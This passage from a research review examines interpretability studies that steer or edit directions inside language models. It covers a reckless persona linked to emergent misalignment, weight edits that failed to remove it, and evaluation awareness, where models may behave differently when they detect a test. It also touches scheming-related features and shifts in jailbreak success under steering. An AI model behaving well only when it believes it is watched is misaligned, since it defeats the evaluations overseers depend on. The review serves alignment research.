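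Injection gives good evidence of control, since the answers stayed at least 98% coherent and the effect grew steadily with injection strength. However, the directions come from prompts telling the model that a reckless person is speaking, so adding them may only make the model play that role.

Nadaf also tested whether editing the weights after training eliminates the misalignment, which few studies attempt. One edit stopped certain weights from writing along the directions. Injecting the directions again brought the behaviour back at the same dose as in the unedited model. This is only weak evidence that the removal failed, because the injection supplies what the edited weights can no longer write, and later layers should respond to it as before. There is stronger evidence from extracting the directions afresh from the edited model, where about 97% of the result lay within the space that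 the edit was supposed to have cleared.

The form of the edit can even reverse the result. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) on a 7-billion-parameter model, in which steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute this to the subtraction pushing the model's value along the direction below zero, which training then compensates for. The numbers are uncertain because the experiment used one training run per condition, but the result is another reason not to treat subtracting a direction as removing it.

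### Whether the model thinks it is in a test

If a model behaves well only when it represents the conversation as a test, its good behaviour is poor evidence of the goals it will pursue in ordinary use. Researchers have therefore tried to edit this representation, which they call evaluation awareness, to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers along a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. The model became worse at telling the two apart on one benchmark, and the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from it shifted by 7.5 percentage points. Random vectors had no such effects. According to the paper, whether the representation appears causal depends on the strength of the intervention. The result therefore shows that steering along this direction can control the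 model's behavior, but not whether the model relies on the direction at its ordinary values.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) explains why random vectors aren't a sufficient control here. Steering might change the model's awareness of the test, which then changes its behaviour. Or the vector might overlap with a direction that controls refusal, and so change awareness and behaviour separately. Both would change in either case, and a random vector can't distinguish the two cases because it would be unlikely to overlap much with the refusal direction. One way to test this would be to remove the refusal direction from the vector before steering, as Nadaf did with the assistant direction, and see whether the effect remains.

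The same paper describes a stronger case from Hua and colleagues (2026), who steered a model organism, which is a model trained to have a particular problem so that researchers can study it. Steering made the model behave more as it would in ordinary use, even though the prompt still contained a sign that it was a test. The interpretation of the steering is more secure here because the researchers trained the model's behaviour to depend on such signs, but the result doesn't show that models without this training have the same dependence.

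*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with features related to scheming raised the model's evaluation awareness. Steering with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, raised it by a similar amount. Without that comparison, the first result would suggest a link between secret aims and alertness to tests. The paper argues that apparent misalignment in such tests may come from models trying to give researchers what they seem to expect. The steering result supports the more limited conclusion that the effect isn't specific to scheming.

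A model that never says it is in a test may still represent that it is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that an internal representation of being in a test did not reliably predict whether a model would mention it, although steering along that representation changed how often several models mentioned it.

### Which claims each study tested

The table applies the claims from the previous section. "Control only" means that steering changed the behaviour, but the study did not show that the state affects the behaviour at its ordinary values. None of these studies tried to show that a goal was absent.

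| Study and state | Association | Sufficiency | Use | Completeness | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues: location of the cheese | Supported | Partial, and weaker far from the usual route | Supported for finding the cheese, open for wanting it | Probably fails, since moving real cheese works better | Open |
| Bush and colleagues: Sokoban plan | Supported | Supported for the route, open for the goal | Left to the later study | Open | Open |
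| Taufeeque and colleagues: Sokoban plan | Supported | Supported for single moves | Supported for the remembered plan | Open | Open |
| Wang and colleagues: toxic persona | Supported | Control only | Open, since subtraction isn't removal | Fails, since other features also contribute | Open |
| *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*: persona features | Shift in activity measured, but it did not predict steering | Control only | Open | Open | Open |
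| Nadaf: reckless persona | Supported | Control only | About a third of the behaviour | Open | Tested, and the weight edits failed |
| *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*: being in a test | Supported | Control only | Open | Open | Open |
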